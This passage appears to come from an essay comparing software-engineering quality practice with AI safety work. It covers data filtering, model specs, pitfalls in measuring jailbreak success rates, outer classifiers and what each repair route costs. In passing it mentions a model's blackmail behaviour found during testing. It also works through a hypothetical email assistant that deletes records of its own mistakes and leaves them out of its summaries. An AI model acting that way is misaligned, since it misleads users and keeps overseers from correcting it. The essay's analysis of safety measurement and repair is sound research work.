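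|---|---|---|---|
| State exactly what is wanted | Proofs and tests need something to check against | A constitution or model spec | Holds in part |
| Prevent defects where they arise | Later work builds on the mistake | Filtering and checking the training data | Holds in part |
| Take small, checkable steps | A new mistake must be in the latest step | Testing the model during training | Holds in part |
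| Use a notation with one meaning | Tools can work out what the program does | None | Fails |
| Produce evidence along the way | Reconstructing it later is expensive | Records of data, filters and tests | Holds |
| Keep the critical part small | People can check a small part thoroughly | Checks outside the network | Holds, outside the network |

### The principles one by one

One software lesson is to state exactly what is wanted. The closest thing to a specification for a commercial model is a prose document such as Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). Anthropic calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude", so Anthropic can use it to decide what counts as a fault, as Praxis did with its specifications. But no tool can prove that a model complies with it.

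The constitution also shapes the model, because Anthropic uses it in training. Its explanations therefore affect the model, whereas deleting the English explanations from a Z specification would not change the program. Li and colleagues found that models were less likely to misuse their safety rules when the specs gave reasons for them. Exactness helps in a model spec, but explanations matter too.

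**Preventing defects where they arise** works fairly well for dangerous knowledge but less well for behaviour. A harmful document is not a defect in the way a wrong line of code is, and models trained only on safe text were easier to misuse.

Even text written for safety can backfire. O'Brien and colleagues added false documents about biological threats to midtraining, hoping to make the real knowledge harder to restore. The documents gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. The team suspects the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

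To take **small, checkable steps**, Chapman wants analysis that runs on an unfinished program and gives results that still hold when the other parts are added. Testing a half-trained model is possible and worthwhile. Anthropic's checks during Claude 4's training revealed the blackmail problem and showed that the model had become easier to jailbreak. But later training can overturn a result. The model that Tice and colleagues trained on stories of misaligned AI seemed to become more aligned during midtraining, even though it was still being trained on such stories.

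Small steps are more useful in preparing the data, where they can show which stage deserves the most effort. Kutasov and colleagues produced their advice dialogues in stages and tested the effect of leaving one out. Skipping the revision of the answers undid most of the benefit, but skipping the revision of the users' questions raised the rate of misaligned actions only from about 1% to 2%, which could be chance.

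**A notation should have one meaning.** Chapman warns that a program with undefined behaviour often "seems to work most of the time", which gives programmers false confidence. Training examples can also be ambiguous, and Li's cheese chats taught two models different values. Kutasov's team found that format matters too, with models learning facts about the constitution better from documents than from chats containing the same information. They suspect that the chats partly taught the models that an assistant makes things up when asked about itself.

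In another experiment, adding descriptions of tools to the safety training substantially reduced misbehaviour in the blackmail-style tests, even though the training tasks didn't require any tools. Nobody could have predicted this effect by reading the training examples, whereas SPARK was designed to let engineers work out how a program will behave from its code.

**Produce evidence along the way.** The case for this may be even stronger for models, because no test of the finished model can replace a record of its training text. But developers publish little of this evidence. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful text, but none said precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one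 harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests.

**The critical part should be small.** CaMeL's interpreter and the seL4 kernel are small enough for people to check closely. An ordinary language model has no comparable part, where the same weights contribute to many abilities. Roland's removable modules come closer, but only for knowledge.

Classifiers around a model follow the principle in a weaker sense. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes one version in which a first check that uses little compute sends only about 10% of exchanges to a stronger classifier. Neither the check nor the classifier comes with a proof.

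### Why models have no defect density

The logic error Spinellis found in Tokeneer was a single wrong operator. A programmer could replace "and" with "or" and then recheck the code that used the result. Tokeneer also has about 10,000 lines of code however much it is tested, so defects per thousand lines has a fixed denominator, even if people disagree about what counts as a defect.

An attack success rate has no such denominator, because the tester chooses the requests. Adding a thousand easy requests to a test lowers the rate without changing the model. Failures per billion weights would be no better, since a failure doesn't belong to any particular weight. As Kaur points out, a harm rate depends on the model, the method of attack, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the choice of samples.

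The number of attempts alone can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study in which one attack on Llama 2 appeared to succeed 89% of the time and another 31%. The first attack got 392 attempts at each request and was counted as successful if its best answer was harmful, while the second got one attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

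The failure rate also depends on whether it is counted per prompt or per answer. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which Kaur analyses, gave 4 problem cases among 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But the company had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all. If only one answer to each of the four prompts was harmful, the rate per answer was 0.24%, and if all five were, it was 1.2%. The report doesn't give the rate per answer, which is the one that matters to users because they receive answers.

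Two test sets can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose model A resists plain requests well but disguised ones poorly, while model B resists the two more evenly. A could rank higher on a test set of plain requests, and B on a set of disguised ones.

| | Model A complies | Model B complies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 2% | 10% |
| Disguised requests | 30% | 15% |
| Test with 900 plain and 100 disguised | 4.8% | 10.5% |
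| Test with 500 plain and 500 disguised | 16.0% | 12.5% |

Model A looks twice as safe as the other model in one test and less safe in the second, though both models are unchanged. The ranking flips when disguised requests make up about 35% of the test. Which model is safer in use depends on what people will ask, and attackers will mostly use whichever requests work.

Shang and colleagues found something similar in their experiments. After mathematics training, the larger Llama model with ordinary safety training complied with 28% of the requests in one set, compared with 10% for the version that had learned from SafeLM. On another set, JailbreakBench, the model with ordinary safety training complied less often, with 15% of requests compared with 18%. JailbreakBench has only 100 requests, so this difference is three answers and may be chance.

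Errors in scoring can create a difference where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give a harmful answer half the time, and an automatic judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rate is:

measured rate = share of harmful answers caught × true rate + share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)

For the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. For the second, the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Both systems give harmful answers equally often, and the second seems much more dangerous only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

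The effect of a repair is also harder to measure in a model. Removing one of Tokeneer's five known defects would leave four, but training a model to stop one kind of failure adjusts weights that it uses for everything else. The repair may create a new failure or just hide the old one from the test. The developer has to measure the overall failure rate again, and common test sets are too small to do this well. Kaur calculates that a test with 520 requests, the size of a popular set called AdvBench, has only a 23% chance of detecting that a failure rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%. For an 80% chance, the developer would need about 3,700 requests for each version of the model, and often more, because many test requests are variations on the same template and give less information than independent ones.

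### What each route costs

The best public figures for comparing how much computing each route takes come from Tice's and O'Brien's models, which both have 6.9 billion weights and were trained on about 550 billion tokens. The table gives computing in H100-hours, each of which is an hour's work by one Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI. The figures for repeating midtraining, the extra stage and the advice dialogues are estimates, made by scaling the computing used in a full run by the number of tokens.

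| Route | Training text | Computing | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering before pretraining | About 550 billion tokens to check | About 2,900 H100-hours | No general loss found |
| Full run with aligned documents | About 550 billion tokens | About 20,000 H100-hours | Average score falls from 49% to 45% |
| Repeating midtraining with aligned documents | 50 billion tokens | 1,400–1,800 H100-hours | Falls from 49% to 47% |
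| Extra stage after midtraining | 1 billion tokens | 30–40 H100-hours | Falls from 49% to 47% |
| Advice dialogues in post-training | 3 million tokens | About 5 minutes on one H100 | – |
| Outer classifier | None for the model itself | About 1% more per answer | Refuses 0.05% of harmless requests |

Tice and colleagues price a full run, including post-training, at about $35,000. Commercial models cost far more. Olmo 3's larger model took up to 1.16 million processor-hours before post-training, or about $2 million at Tice's hourly price. Developing a method also takes several runs. O'Brien's team had a $476,000 computing contract for all its pretraining.

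Filtering takes few arithmetic operations compared with training, but a larger share of processor time. O'Brien and colleagues' estimate of 0.83% counts operations, about half of which went into writing extra examples for the classifier. The filtering run occupied 80 processors for a day and a half, or 18% of the 15,632 processor-hours that one of their training runs took. The share of processor time is larger presumably because the processors were much less busy during filtering than during training. After filtering the text once, the team could reuse it for other models.

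Most of the computing and labor for the later stages goes into work other than the stages themselves. An extra stage changes the base model, so the developer has to repeat post-training. In Tice's case, post-training covered about 4 billion tokens and so took several times as much computing as the stage itself. Tice's team also had language models write about 15 million documents, and Kutasov's dialogues went through several rounds of drafting and revision. The five minutes in the table don't include this writing or the time researchers spent on versions that didn't work.

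Ability losses also differ by subject. On a broad test of knowledge, Tice's unmodified model scored 53%, the model trained on aligned documents throughout scored 51%, and both models that received them late scored 47%. But on basic science questions, the two late models did much better than the one trained on the documents throughout. Each figure comes from a single run.

An outer classifier takes little computing at first, but it keeps using more for as long as people use the model. By a standard estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running the model takes about two. A classifier that adds 1% to the computing needed to run the model therefore adds 0.02 operations per weight for each token. It would use as much computing as a full retraining only after the model had processed 300 times as many tokens as it was trained on, or 165 trillion for a model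 like Tice's. With the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers, it would take only 13 times as many. The classifier would probably cost as much money as retraining sooner than these figures suggest, since processors usually work less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is training.

### A fault found after release

Suppose a company sells an email assistant built on a model with the same training costs as Tice's. After release, staff discover that in 1% of tasks the assistant makes a mistake and then deletes the record of it.

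The quickest response is a rule outside the network that stops the assistant from deleting records. An ordinary program can enforce the rule however the user phrases the request. The model doesn't change, so earlier tests of it remain valid. But the rule doesn't make the assistant honest, and the assistant may still leave the mistake out of its summary for the user. Catching that omission would take a classifier, which would sometimes be wrong.

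The company could then post-train the model on a few million tokens about admitting mistakes, including the reasons for doing so and examples with tools present. The computing would cost almost nothing. Testing would take longer, and should include situations unlike the training examples, because Kutasov found that a model can pass familiar tests without improving elsewhere. If the repair removed the fault, about 300 clean runs would show with 95% confidence that the rate was now below 1%. Showing that a partial repair had halved the rate would take thousands of runs. The company would also have to repeat its other safety tests, because the repair changed the weights.

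If the dishonesty kept returning in new forms, the company could go back to the base model and add a stage of training on documents about honest AI. Together with new post-training, this might take 200 H100-hours and cost $350. The new assistant might differ from the old one in ways customers notice.

Retraining from scratch would cost about a hundred times as much. It would help only if the company knew what to change in the training text, since the same text would probably produce the same fault. For this fault, the sensible course is to add the rule immediately, post-train as soon as the data are ready, and save the new documents for the next base model.

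If the fault is that the model knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a classifier is still the first step. But post-training can only suppress that knowledge, so removing it reliably requires filtering the training text and training the model again.

Shang and colleagues tested a cheaper approach, using one of O'Brien's filtered models to train an ordinary model, Zephyr, to lack the knowledge. The resulting model scored 31% on questions about biological threats, where guessing scores 25%. After mathematics training, its score stayed within a point of that, while the score of a Zephyr model treated with the unlearning method RMU rose from 28% to 36%. However, it averaged 51% on tests of general ability, compared with 57% for the RMU version. The approach is promising as a retrofit, but the researchers didn't try to restore the knowledge by training on papers about biological threats,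 as a determined attacker would.

### When late repairs cost more

Late repairs to a model's behaviour often cost less to train than early ones, whereas in software late repairs usually cost more. The developer already knows what went wrong, and the repair takes far less computing than a full training run. The difference from software is clearest when the developer controls the weights, the fault shows up in tests, and later training doesn't bring it back.

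Late repairs still add to the work of checking. Praxis's engineers could often check only the software around a change, but a model's developer has to retest everything that matters after each round of training. A fault can also do more harm the longer it goes unrepaired, and the price of computing doesn't include that harm.

The software rule that late repairs take more work than early ones holds for dangerous knowledge. Filtering the data before O'Brien's training runs took about 18% of the processor time of one run. A developer who decides to filter after training has to do the filtering and then repeat the whole run, which takes more than six times as much processor time as filtering first. Counted in arithmetic operations, the ratio is about 120. Both ratios are within the range that software engineers claim for late repairs.

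Late repairs may also take more work when the aim is to give a model values that it applies in unfamiliar situations. Minder's late start worked less well for this than its early start, and a developer who starts late might have to keep adding examples for each new situation. That evidence comes from small models, so it is a weak reason to retrain a large one.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't ensure that a later fix reaches every copy, whatever the fault. The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, warns that there is no way to recall all the copies that people have downloaded. The developer can release a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.
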